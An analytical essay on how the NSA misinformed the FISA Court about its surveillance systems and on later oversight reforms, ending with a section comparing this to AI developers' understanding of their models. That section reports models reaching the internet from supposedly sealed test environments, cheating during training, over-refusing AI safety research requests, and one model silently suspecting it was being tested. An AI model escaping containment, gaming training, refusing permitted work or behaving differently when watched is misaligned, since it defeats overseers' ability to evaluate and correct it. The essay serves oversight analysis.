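The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved most of what the government requested, including the collection of phone calls and of multi-communication transactions (MCTs) in which the active user was the target. It also accepted the NSA's procedures for choosing targets, although Judge Bates had just found that the agency was knowingly collecting domestic messages.

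Section 702 prohibits the government from intentionally acquiring a message if it knows, when it acquires it, that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it had acquired domestic messages unintentionally, because of a "failure" of its technical means. Bates rejected this because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew it would collect such messages. But the prohibition depends on what the agency knows about each message when it collects it. The devices could not tell where the people in an MCT were, so the NSA never had the knowledge that would have made the collection illegal. On his reading, the legal test was easier to pass with equipment that could detect less. Bates said the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of the law.

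The court ruled against the NSA on how it handled the messages after collecting them. The NSA had proposed a banner telling analysts how to recognise and handle MCTs. An analyst who wanted to use a message from an MCT would check whether it concerned a target, but did not have to do anything about the others. If someone noticed a wholly domestic message, the NSA would have to delete the whole transaction. Otherwise, the MCT would go back into the database unmarked for at least five years, and the next analyst to open it would have to repeat the check. Bates found that this approach tended to maximise the irrelevant material the NSA kept, although FISA required the agency to minimise it. He asked why the NSA could not mark the transactions, restrict them to specially trained staff or delete them sooner. At the hearing, the government had admitted that marking them would be better and that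 it had not yet assessed whether it could.

For much the same reasons, Bates held that the procedures were unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The government pointed out that the protected messages were a small fraction of the 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year. Bates replied that tens of thousands was still a very large number. He was concerned mainly about messages that did not mention a target. Domestic "about" messages concerned him less because he thought they were likely enough to contain useful intelligence. The 46,000 figure, the least reliable in the opinion, therefore had little influence on the outcome. The decision depended more on the volume of unrelated messages inside MCTs, which was also uncertain, and on rules that let the NSA keep them.

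In another footnote, Bates wrote that he was troubled to learn of a third "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection programme in less than three years. The other two concerned the phone records and the Internet metadata. He gave the government thirty days to correct the procedures or stop collecting MCTs in which the active user was not known to be a target. The public could not read the opinion until 21 August 2013, when the Director of National Intelligence released a redacted version, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

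### New rules and old data

The government chose to correct the procedures, and the new procedures took effect on 31 October. They required the NSA to separate the transactions most likely to contain unrelated messages involving Americans and to store them where only specially trained analysts could see them. Nobody could move a transaction out of this storage until an analyst had determined that it contained no wholly domestic message, and any transaction moved out was permanently marked. Analysts who wanted to use part of any MCT had to record the checks they had made. The NSA would keep upstream data for two years instead of five after the court's authorisation expired.

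The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved these rules on 30 November. They closely resembled the suggestions Bates had made in October, which shows that he could propose sensible controls once he understood what the NSA was collecting. One of the marking requirements applied only to software that could record analysts' comments, and some of the agency's software could not. The court said it expected the NSA to fix this over time. The government had also promised that analysts would not search upstream data using Americans' names or addresses, a rule the NSA later broke.

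The NSA still had several years of data it had collected under the old description. FISA makes it a crime to use or disclose information from electronic surveillance if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the law did not authorise the surveillance. Bates ordered the government to explain why this prohibition did not apply to the older data. In the *Government's Response to October 13 2011 Briefing Order* (2011), the government argued that it did not apply and said that the NSA could not separate the older transactions in the way the new rules required. It said the agency would apply the rest of the rules to them and let them expire sooner.

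In April 2012, the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had decided to delete all the data it could identify as collected upstream before 31 October 2011. The court reported later that year that the NSA had completed the deletion as far as was reasonably feasible. The agency also traced the intelligence reports that relied on this data. If it could not confirm that a report relied only on messages to, from or about legitimate targets, it told the recipients to ask permission before using the report again.

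Some of the data had gone into databases where the NSA might no longer be able to identify it as upstream collection. The court said the criminal law did not cover such data if the agency could not identify it with reasonable effort, because nobody would then have reason to know the surveillance was unauthorised. It considered the remaining issues resolved and never ruled on the government's argument that the earlier collection fell outside the criminal law altogether.

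## Who failed to understand the systems, and was it misunderstanding?

The record of 2009 and 2011 fits two explanations. People at the NSA may have misunderstood their own systems, or the court's rules, and passed the mistake on to the judges. Or some of them may have understood and found it convenient to leave the judges with a wrong impression. The difference matters for AI regulation because a regulator's expert staff can correct a developer's mistake, but they can't examine something the developer never mentions.

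A comprehension gap is the difference between what a system does and what the people who answer for it, or oversee it, believe it does. The gap is internal if people inside the organisation are wrong about their own system, and external if the organisation has the right information but its overseer doesn't. A false statement in a court filing can come from either kind of gap, and a judge who reads it can't tell which.

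### Five failures behind the false descriptions

Nobody at the NSA understood the whole phone-records system, so the court's understanding was incomplete too. Engineers identified the second automated tool only after Alexander had explained the alert list to the court. If a judge had asked in January for a list of every tool that searched the records, the NSA would probably have given an incomplete one that its writers believed was complete. In its order of 2 March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) noted that the NSA staff who knew the court's rules were still working out how the agency's own systems used the data.

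Several people knew the truth about the alert list but did not write or correct the agency's account to the court. Of the eleven people whom Alexander named in the papers from Burton, three programme managers and two lawyers received the reports to the court. The two computer scientists, the technical director and the technical support employee did not. Other staff, whom Alexander could not count, handled the alerts and judged whether the numbers met the court's standard. They must often have dealt with unapproved numbers, but he thought it unlikely that they knew how the agency had described the process to the court. Poor communication inside the agency thus caused an external gap, in which the agency had a fact that the court lacked.

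The NSA and the court understood the phrase "archived data" differently. The signals intelligence directorate, the NSA's lawyers and the inspector general's office all read it the same way, so further checks by those offices would probably have confirmed the mistake, and someone from outside had to ask what the phrase covered.

By 1 June 2011 the government could explain to Bates how the upstream collection devices handled a transaction and why they could not separate the messages inside it. The agency could therefore have corrected the court's picture of the equipment from what it already knew. But neither the agency nor the court knew how many domestic messages the devices collected, because nobody had measured what they brought in.

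The NSA also assumed that a safeguard worked without testing it. When it told a judge about its collection filters at a hearing on 27 August 2008, the filter at one site had already been out of action for four weeks. The agency had not checked the assurance it gave, so its own mistaken belief became the court's. A clearer description would have exposed the confusion over "archived data", but exposing this fault required someone to test the filter with data that it should reject and see what came through.

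### How much the NSA did not understand

It is probably common for no one person to understand all of a large computer system, so Alexander's admission does not by itself show that the NSA failed to understand its own. An organisation can cope if its documents explain how the parts fit together. The NSA's documents seem not to have done so, since the review team had to begin by drawing a diagram.

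Ignorance of the systems is the natural explanation for some of the violations. Analysts did not know which records they were searching, and the agency's lawyers did not know about the second tool. Walton concluded that the NSA had never adequately designed its technology and practices to comply with the rules. But ignorance does not explain the alert list. Its designers deliberately divided it into approved and unapproved numbers, which the software treated differently. They understood the system but either misread the rule or chose a reading that suited them, and other people then described the system wrongly.

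The 2011 evidence that the NSA's engineers were ignorant is even weaker. In his October opinion for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Bates wrote that the disclosure "fundamentally alters the Court's understanding" of the collection and that the government had misinformed him. He did not find that the devices had surprised the people who built them. The equipment was working as designed, and its designers almost certainly knew that it copied whole transactions.

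They may not have known what the judges had approved. The court had authorised collecting "about" messages in specific categories, but the devices collected any transaction that mentioned a selector, even outside those categories. Anyone who knew both the equipment and the court's categories would have seen the mismatch quickly. The public record does not show whether anyone knew both before April 2011 or, if so, whether they spoke up.

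Internet companies keep changing their protocols, and users can often customise a service, so Bates accepted that nobody could specify exactly what upstream collection would pick up in future. Any count would therefore soon go out of date, but that doesn't excuse going three years without one, or giving a description that left out bundled messages.

### The case for convenience or concealment

Walton was suspicious from the start. On 28 January 2009, two weeks after the first notice, he called the alert list an apparent "flagrant violation" of his order. He asked whether he should use the court's contempt powers or refer anyone for investigation. By March he had rejected the "archived data" reading, which he said "strains credulity". The NSA was claiming to have misunderstood the suspicion rule, which the government itself had proposed.

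His alternative explanation, that the agency had decided to treat these records like its other collections, is a serious criticism but not an accusation of lying. An agency can process new data with its existing systems out of habit, or because rebuilding them is expensive, and only later discover how poorly its handling of the data matches what it promised.

Marcy Wheeler, an independent journalist, goes further and concludes that the NSA lied to the court. In *The “Accidental” Phone Dragnet Violations IDed in 2009*, on her blog emptywheel, she argues that the violations were features of Stellar Wind, the surveillance programme that the government ran before it sought the court's approval, and that the NSA never switched them off. She cites an inspector general's report on Stellar Wind, which described an alert list that the NSA ran automatically against incoming phone records.

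Wheeler is right about the continuity, and Alexander told the court that the alert process predated its first order. But the NSA did change the process. Under Stellar Wind, the software automatically chained the numbers on the list. Two days after the court's first order, a manager told staff to rebuild the list, and the new version allowed automatic chaining in the court's records only from approved numbers. Staff who meant to ignore the suspicion rule would have had little reason to do this. The change fits better with staff who applied the rule at the stage where they thought it began. That reading also let the daily comparison continue.

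Wheeler also argues from repetition. *The NSA Has Never Not Been Violating FISA* (emptywheel, 2016) lists four, possibly five, occasions on which the court caught the NSA illegally surveilling Americans. The list includes violations that Judge Thomas Hogan described in November 2015. Repeated errors in the agency's favour look suspicious, but such a list can contain only errors of that kind, because nobody would have reported a violation if the NSA had described a system as more intrusive than it was. The NSA also made at least one mistake that gained it nothing obvious, when the reports overstated the size of the alert list.

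The Internet metadata programme is the hardest to explain innocently. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had ordered additional oversight, including spot checks, and virtually every record contained unauthorised data, so even a small check of the records' contents should have found it. In emptywheel's *The Internet Dragnet Was a Clusterfuck … and NSA Didn’t Care*, Wheeler argues that an inspector general's report from early 2007 undermines the good-faith account of this programme. Indifference, the charge in her title, seems a better explanation than a plan to deceive, because a violation visible in nearly every record would be hard to hide. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread, Internet Dragnet 4*, the NSA's own end-to-end report in late 2009 relied mostly on the claim that staff had not realised what the original order meant. This was the second time in a year that the agency had explained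 a long-running violation as a misreading.

Senator Ron Wyden's experience suggests that the government could also choose not to know. In December 2007 the Office of Management and Budget said it would "likely be impossible" to count the people in the United States whose communications the government reviewed under the new law. On 14 July 2011 Wyden and Mark Udall wrote to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask whether this was still true and whether he could at least estimate the number. According to emptywheel's timeline, Clapper replied on 26 July and refused to give figures or describe compliance incidents. The NSA was sampling upstream traffic for Bates at the time and delivered the results three weeks later.

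Wheeler calls the refusal brazen and points out that in September the NSA rechecked its single messages in 48 hours. But the senators wanted a number of people across everything collected under the law, while Bates got an estimate of domestic messages in one part of that collection. Clapper could truthfully have told the senators that he did not have their figure and that a partial count was under way. The government gave them nothing, but it made the partial count for Bates, who, unlike the senators, could refuse its application.

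In the summer of 2010, Bates had ruled on whether the NSA could use Internet metadata it had collected without permission. The government argued that the criminal ban on using unlawfully collected data applied only to intentional violations of the court's orders. Bates disagreed but allowed officials to use data if they neither knew nor had reason to know that its collection was unauthorised. He warned them against "cultivating a state of deliberate ignorance" when a reasonable inquiry would probably reveal the truth.

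emptywheel's *John Bates’ TWO Wiretapping Warnings* treats this as an invitation to avoid finding out. About ten months later the government disclosed the problem with upstream collection, and Wheeler says it agreed to count only a small part of the American material. Her criticism underrates the words "reason to know", which prevent an official from simply looking away. But a court that wants to enforce them must show what an inquiry would have found, and this court relied on the NSA to make the inquiry.

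### The government's defence

In February 2009, the Justice Department argued that the court had no grounds to hold anyone in contempt. Civil contempt is meant mainly to force someone to comply, and the NSA had already shut down the alert list. Criminal contempt punishes a past act, but it requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that someone broke an order wilfully, and recklessness counts as wilful. The NSA's operators had followed procedures that its lawyers approved, and one of those lawyers had added a reminder of the suspicion rule. The department said everyone who helped draft the August 2006 report believed its description was accurate.

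This last claim goes too far. The reviewer from the signals intelligence directorate thought the passage "legally correct", which is a judgment about whether the programme was lawful. But the passage made a factual claim, and someone who knew about the unapproved numbers could believe it only by taking "alert list" to mean the approved part of the list. People do use words that loosely, so the reviewer may have been honest. Even so, the explanation holds only if a careful reader missed the plain meaning of a sentence he or she had been asked to check.

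The same report also disclosed that some American numbers were on the alert list only because they had been in direct contact with an approved foreign number. The agency promised to remove them and change its software "to avoid any appearance of circumventing the procedures". This counts in the NSA's favour, because an official trying to hide how the list worked would have been unlikely to draw a judge's attention to a doubtful feature of it. But the disclosure also shows that someone was comparing the list with the court's rules in August 2006, which makes it odder that the unapproved foreign numbers went unnoticed.

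Alexander said that staff had always been forthcoming with overseers and that he had found no attempt to withhold information. Yet the directorate had told the inspector general's office that the numbers on the list were approved, which was false. At least one directorate employee believed that the office had been fully briefed on the process. Miscommunication could explain both the false statement and the employee's belief. Alexander relied partly on what his subordinates and lawyers told him, so his assurance cannot settle whether one of them misled him.

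The motive for concealment also looks modest in hindsight, because alerts led to only 31 of the programme's 275 intelligence reports. Nobody could have known this in 2006, when the NSA thought contact between a foreign suspect and an American number might signal an imminent attack.

The government's best evidence of good faith is that it reported the errors. In January 2009 the Justice Department notified the court in writing six days after the briefing at which its lawyers learned how the alert list worked. In 2011 it told Bates about bundled messages before he found any sign of them. Lawfare, an online publication about national security law, notes that Bates credited the government with disclosing the error while calling the error itself a "substantial misrepresentation". In September, Bates (2012) again wrote that the government had "materially misrepresented" the scope of upstream collection.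 The phrase means that the description was wrong on a point that mattered, whether or not the error was deliberate.

Self-reporting is good evidence about the people who reported. It is weaker evidence about those who had known for years how the systems worked. The court's rules also required disclosure once the Justice Department understood the problem. Walton's March order left open whether anyone acted with intent, so the lack of a finding does not clear anyone. The order contained no contempt finding and no referral.

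For the phone records, the most likely explanation is an honest mistake that lasted because it was convenient. The agency kept using an old process under new legal rules, chose the interpretation that changed the process least, and had no reason to question a report that the court kept accepting. The public evidence does not prove deliberate deception. For the Internet metadata, indifference is at least as plausible as misunderstanding. For upstream collection, the record shows too little about what the engineers knew, and when, to tell whether they were unaware of the problem, knew and said nothing, or explained it to lawyers who oversimplified the description.

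### Different causes need different remedies

The remedies that the government offered in February 2009 were designed for honest error. The NSA's lawyers would consult the Justice Department on significant legal interpretations and send it their procedures and training materials. Lawyers from both agencies would approve new automated searches and meet operational staff before every renewal. These steps could well have caught the misreading of "archived data", because Justice Department lawyers recognised the problem as soon as someone explained the alert list. A meeting would not have revealed a tool that nobody present knew about, or a broken filter that nobody had tested.

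Judges could also learn more by seeing a system for themselves. Drawing on a government notice, emptywheel's *John Bates Intervened in the Phone Dragnet Problems* describes a demonstration that Walton, Bates and Hogan attended on 1 September 2009, apparently at the NSA. The agency used a current operation concerning a possible threat to the United States to present the information. This was a useful and persuasive way to explain unfamiliar software, but the NSA chose the example, and a demonstration can show only the features the presenter runs.

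To detect concealment, a court needs evidence that the agency does not control. If the court had employed an excellent software engineer in August 2006, the engineer would have read a clear, precise and false account of a list of approved numbers, with no technical reason to doubt it. With access to the list itself, the engineer would have discovered in an afternoon that the account was false, whether it was a mistake or a lie.

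If an organisation avoids finding things out, its overseer has to make ignorance a disadvantage. Bates did this in 2011 by refusing to assume that the transactions the NSA could not classify were free of domestic messages. Because he might refuse approval, the agency had a reason to count those messages.

Walton's requirement that the court approve each phone number worked without a finding on motive, because it took the decision away from the people whose honesty or competence was in doubt. In a statement quoted by emptywheel, Wyden and Udall later argued that because the court could handle these requests one by one, the agencies did not need bulk collection. But the requirement applied only to data covered by the court's orders. Wheeler writes in *The Week* that while the Internet metadata programme was still running, the NSA piloted similar analysis of Americans' metadata that it had collected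 under Executive Order 12333. The NSA did not need a judge's approval to analyse that data, and it extended the practice to the whole agency in early 2011.

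## Did later reforms stop the court from being misinformed?

The reforms that followed 2009 made the government better at finding its own violations, but the FISA Court still received incomplete accounts of what surveillance systems did. It learned in 2016 that NSA analysts had often broken the 2011 upstream rules, and by 2025 that FBI agents had been searching for Americans' messages with a tool that bypassed the required checks. Between those discoveries, the NSA deleted about two and a half years of phone records because companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. As far as the public record shows, government staff noticed all three problems first. The court's new outside advisers and the independent board that reviews surveillance programmes seem to have found none of them.

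### A compliance office, a review board and outside advisers

The NSA appointed a director of compliance in the summer of 2009, as the end-to-end review was finishing, and Congress wrote the post into law the following year. By 2013 about 300 people at the agency worked on compliance, roughly four times as many as in 2009. They turned court orders into requirements for engineers, checked whether systems met them, and verified factual statements before the agency sent them to its overseers. This was a sensible response to the lack of shared understanding the review had found. But the compliance staff worked for the NSA's director, and their findings reached the judges only through the agency's lawyers and the Justice Department.

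The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent agency within the executive branch. Its members can read classified files, question officials and publish their conclusions. The board has five seats and needs at least three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). President Trump fired all three Democrats shortly after he returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). They included Edward Felten, a computer scientist, and their removal left Beth Williams as the only member.

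The board had published long unclassified descriptions of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023. Its staff issued a third review, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), on 2 April 2026, but no board with a quorum voted on it. The staff also had to take the government's word on some things. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help with collection, and officials promised to apply it narrowly. The only evidence in the report's summary that they kept this promise is that the government "has reported to PCLOB" that it did.

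Congress also tried to give the judges advice from outside the government. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, the court keeps a panel of amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who advise a judge and can argue against the government's position. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) describes them as independent experts with security clearances, whom the court can appoint in cases that raise novel or important legal issues. The act also lets a judge appoint someone for technical expertise. The first five panel members were all lawyers. The court later added at least one technologist, Ben Johnson, a former NSA employee who went on to found cybersecurity companies.

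Appointing an amicus when a case seems novel is a poor way to catch factual errors. A judge who believes a false description sees nothing novel in it, so the case that most needs an outsider can look routine. Judge Howard, for example, would have had no reason to appoint an amicus in August 2006.

Judges also used the panel unevenly. Thomas Hogan appointed Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, for the 2015 review of Section 702, but Rosemary Collyer decided the next round without an amicus, although it turned out to involve much worse violations. Since April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) has required an amicus to take part in every annual Section 702 review.

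Amici can get rules changed when they know the facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes a case involving the use of Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. An amicus warned the court that vetting could reveal Americans' identities, and the court limited what the NSA could pass on. (The post suggests that the limits may go too far.) The risk was apparent from a proposal that the government had submitted to the court. Amici work from such documents and cannot log in to NSA systems to check whether they are accurate.

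### The upstream searches that the NSA disclosed in 2016

After Bates's 2011 ruling, NSA analysts were not allowed to search upstream Internet data using Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers. On 24 October 2016, the government told the court that analysts had broken this rule much more often than it had previously reported.

The NSA's inspector general and its compliance staff had discovered the violations in reviews of searches dating back to early 2015. At the court's 4 October 2016 hearing on the renewal of Section 702, nobody from the government mentioned the reviews. Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. The violations had lasted for at least a year and a half, and possibly for most of the five years since the rule took effect.

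The compliance office had therefore done part of its job, and had done better than those who oversaw the phone records before 2009. But in 2016 its findings did not reach the people who briefed the judge. The same kind of failure had occurred with the alert list, but this one is harder to excuse because the problem was documented in formal reviews, not just known to a few employees.

In January 2017 the government blamed the searches mainly on human error but admitted that the software's design had contributed. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. The NSA had fixed the same problem in a phone-records tool after April 2008, but eight years later it had apparently not applied the lesson to a dataset with similar restrictions. A compliance office that checks designs before release should catch this sort of mistake, because the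 wrong default setting is visible in the design.

The reviews had also left out every system that could search upstream data but did not feed the NSA's audit of searches. In early 2017, the NSA and the Justice Department were still trying to identify all of these systems. Collyer, like Walton in 2009, could not have obtained a complete list of the tools that could access the data, even though the NSA by then employed a large staff whose work depended on such a list.

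Collyer twice extended the time she had to decide, and collection continued under the old approval in the meantime. In March 2017 the government proposed to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, known as "about" collection, and she approved the revised programme on 26 April. The NSA kept collecting messages to or from targets upstream, and agreed to delete most of its upstream collection from under the old rules. RISAA has since banned "about" collection outright, and PCLOB found that it has not resumed.

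The change lost the government some intelligence, but it helped the court more than another set of handling rules would have. Since 2011 the judges had relied on marking, separate storage and search limits to protect people whose messages the NSA had little reason to hold. After April 2017 the agency collected far fewer such messages, so a failure in one of those safeguards exposed fewer people.

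### The phone records that the NSA deleted in 2018

The USA FREEDOM Act also ended the bulk collection of phone records in November 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records. Once the court approved a particular number, the NSA sent that number to the companies, which returned records of its calls and the calls of its direct contacts. This should have removed most of the earlier problems, because the agency no longer held a database of everyone's calls that its own software could search improperly.

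On 28 June 2018, the NSA announced that it had begun to delete all the records it had received under this arrangement since 2015. Some months earlier, its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from phone companies. The agency had no authority to receive some of the records, and it could not separate these from the rest. The deletion covered hundreds of millions of records.

The system magnified small errors. NSA officials told reporters that one or more companies had answered requests with a mix of accurate and inaccurate data. If a reply wrongly listed a number as a contact of the target, the NSA could send that number back to the companies and request its call records too. It then received the records of a stranger and everyone the stranger had phoned. The court had approved each initial number based on a correct description of the law and the NSA's software, but the NSA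 still received records beyond what the court had approved.

The NSA did not publish the date of the first bad record, but it deleted everything from 2015 onwards, so the problem could have lasted up to about two and a half years. The failure resembles the broken filter of 2008. The NSA, and through it the court, assumed that the companies' equipment would return the right records, and analysts using the data noticed that it did not. Finding the error required checking a sample of the records against the companies' own. Neither a close reading of the application nor an amicus with a computer science degree would have revealed it.

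The NSA's reaction was better than in 2011, when the government argued for months that it could keep the older upstream data. But the repair did not stop the companies from sending more unauthorised records in October 2018. The agency stopped using the programme early in 2019, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

### Filters that reached Americans' messages

The latest dispute concerns what counts as a search. Agencies hold a large store of communications collected under Section 702, including some to or from Americans. RISAA requires FBI staff to record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search it for an American, and it requires the Justice Department to audit these searches.

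Suppose an agent searches for a foreign suspect's email address and gets thousands of messages. A dropdown menu lets the agent narrow the results to particular participants. If the agent picks an American, the screen shows only the messages that involve that person. The FBI did not at first treat this as a separate search, so agents needed no new reason or approval to do it.

Justice Department overseers learned about the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a law and policy institute that wants Congress to require warrants. The overseers did not use the tool themselves, and the alert list was also discovered by people who did not use it. The court described the violation in a March 2025 opinion. According to Just Security, an online journal on national security law, the government acknowledged that agents using the tool had probably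 followed none of RISAA's procedural rules for searches about Americans.

The court may have had to wait for this information. *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, the Romanian news agency Mediafax's account of a WIRED investigation, puts the department's report to the court in February 2025. If that was the first notice, it came about six months after the overseers learned of the tool, compared with six days for the alert list in 2009. The FBI switched the filter off in March 2025, after it had operated outside the new law for about eleven months, and later brought it back with changes the department had approved.

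The court ruled on filters again on 17 March 2026. The ruling was still secret in early December, so public accounts of it come from senators and the press. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on WIRED and the *New York Times*, reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons and records. The judges reportedly held that narrowing the results to one American's messages is a search for that American. They ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection.

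The Brennan Center infers from press reports that the FBI had been using a second tool much like the first, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones. Ron Wyden told fellow senators in April that the court had found "major compliance problems". His warning about a secret interpretation of Section 702 concerns a different opinion, according to Mother Jones's sources. The Justice Department reportedly appealed the court's finding of compliance problems, but no result is public. It is also not known who first questioned the later filters, or how long the agencies had used them.

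The dispute is much like the one over "archived data", which was also about when a rule began to apply. The FBI read RISAA's rules as applying only once someone typed in an American's name or address, which excluded the dropdown menu. There is a reasonable case for this reading, since the agent had already retrieved the messages through a permitted search and could have found the American's by scrolling. But a person who has to scroll through thousands of messages will usually give up. The rule is meant to make agents justify looking for a particular American, and the filter made it easy to look without a justification.

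A technical adviser might have helped more here than in 2018. An adviser who watched an agent use the menu for five minutes would have seen that it could single out an American, and could have asked the court whether the rule applied. But the adviser would have needed to know that the menu existed, and a log of searches would not have shown that.

Newer software could make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the current rules depend on somebody typing an identifier, which creates a record for auditors. A language model that searches by meaning could return an American's messages in response to a question about who is organising a protest, even though nobody had entered that person's name.

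### The FBI's claim of 99 per cent compliance

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that "our queries, per the FISA Court itself, are over 99 percent compliant". He added that the bureau had introduced a continuous double audit of every Section 702 search. Laperruque (2026) objects that searches made through the filters escaped both the audits and the annual count (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, excerpted in Homeland Security Newswire).

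The published figures are slightly lower than Patel's. PCLOB gives 98.5 per cent for April to November 2024, and the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 per cent for searches about Americans that the FBI had identified and the Justice Department had reviewed. It is dated 19 March 2026, two days after the secret ruling.

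That description is accurate, and it supports the critics' point. If the FBI did not identify the use of a filter as a search, nobody reviewed it, so it could not lower the rate. PCLOB's figure of 98.5 per cent covers eight months in which the first filter was still in use.

The FBI counted 7,413 searches about Americans in 2025. At 98.9 per cent compliance, about 80 of them broke the rules. If agents had made another 1,000 searches through filters that year, none with the required approval, the real compliance rate would have been about 87 per cent. Nobody has published the number of filtered searches, so the 1,000 is only an illustration. But because filtered searches could change the rate this much, a figure near 99 per cent is good evidence about agents who use the ordinary search box and very little evidence about the FBI's searches as a whole.

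The count has the same weakness. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, the official total fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose in 2025. The fall is so large that it probably reflects a real change in behaviour, and RISAA's approval requirement is a plausible cause. But the 2024 total excludes the filtered searches. Part of the later rise could even reflect better records, since the department now counts one use of the filter as several searches, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains.

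More auditing would not have solved this. After years of improper searches, Attorney General William Barr directed the FBI in 2020 to set up an internal auditing office, according to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG). Mother Jones reports that the FBI closed it in May 2025. The inspector general's review that October described the office as understaffed and being moved into another division, and declined to conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past". The Justice Department says it now audits every search for an American. But auditors who work from the log cannot find a search that the software never recorded. They would have to start from the stored messages and check which tools can display them, as the NSA's engineers did when they found the second phone-records tool in 2009.

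### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The day before, the House of Representatives had rejected a short extension by 218 to 198. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK.

The lapse did not stop the collection. The law lets the agencies continue until the court's latest annual approval expires, and phone and Internet companies must still cooperate. That approval came with the March ruling on filters and lasts until 17 March 2027. The new director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began to refuse to cooperate.

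On 29 April, the House passed a bill to renew the law until April 2029, with monthly reviews of every FBI search about an American, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Some members of both parties want to revive the law before the new Congress arrives. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Wyden and others oppose reviving it without major changes, such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

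The law required the government to declassify the March ruling, or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported later that month that the government had missed the deadline. Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the ruling's release by 6 November, along with the names of those responsible for the delay. The fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure has been public since the spring, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the ruling was still unpublished on 4 December.

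## Do AI developers understand their own models and training pipelines?

AI developers know far more about how they train a model than about what the trained model will do. But they have also been wrong about the parts they built themselves. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discovered several such errors. Their models could reach the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, Anthropic's quality tests had missed faults that its users noticed, and graders used in training had been given text they were not supposed to receive. Most of these errors resemble failures at the NSA, and better records or checks could have prevented them. Better records would do less to explain a model's behaviour, because engineers did not design that behaviour.

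### Why nobody can document a model like a database

The NSA could have drawn its system diagram in 2006 instead of 2009, because engineers had chosen every database, tool and filter and somebody could have written those choices down. People also choose or build every part of a training pipeline, so in principle they could keep a full record of it.

Training is an automatic process that starts with billions of numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts text better and later earns more reward on practice tasks. Engineers specify how the adjustment works, but they don't choose the final values or give any weight a purpose. They can inspect every weight and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request.

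A complete record of the training data would help developers trace only some kinds of misbehaviour. In its April 2026 alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguished between misbehaviour that leaves signs in the data from the later stages of training and misbehaviour that does not. If training rewards a model for cheating, someone can find the example. But examples that each look harmless can together teach a bad habit. Anthropic's models, for instance, were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between training datasets, which had made the models more likely to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Checking the examples one at a time would probably not have revealed the cause.

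Developers therefore have to learn about a model by experiment, and experiments can miss things. Anthropic admitted that when it first let its staff use Mythos Preview, it was "not aware of the level of risk" the model posed. It discovered the most worrying behaviour during complex internal use, not in its evaluations. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar forms of cheating, but it was unclear how these would carry over to real work. Anthropic thinks the worrying behaviour was mainly an accidental side effect of training, and would not expect to see behaviour of this kind directly in the training data.

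The closest parallel at the NSA is upstream collection, since nobody could specify in advance exactly what it would pick up. But the NSA knew the rule its devices followed, and only the traffic was unpredictable. An AI developer has no such rule for its model. Even if the developer were completely honest and all its offices shared what they knew, it might still be unable to tell a regulator how the model will behave in a new situation.

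### What interpretability can recover

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from the activity inside it, which can sometimes reveal things that the model's output leaves out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, interpretability tools showed that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing about this in its reasoning.

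Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this. It matters because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. The FISA Court did not face this problem, because the NSA's devices collected the same traffic whether or not a judge was asking about them.

The result also shows how narrow the method is. The researchers were looking for signs of one thing they already had in mind, and finding them does not show what else the model might do. Anthropic gave interpretability a small part in its safety argument. It said it was "further reassured" by the limited amount of such work it had done on recent models, but it relied more on monitoring training data, checking training environments and experience with earlier models. It could not rule out misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the data.

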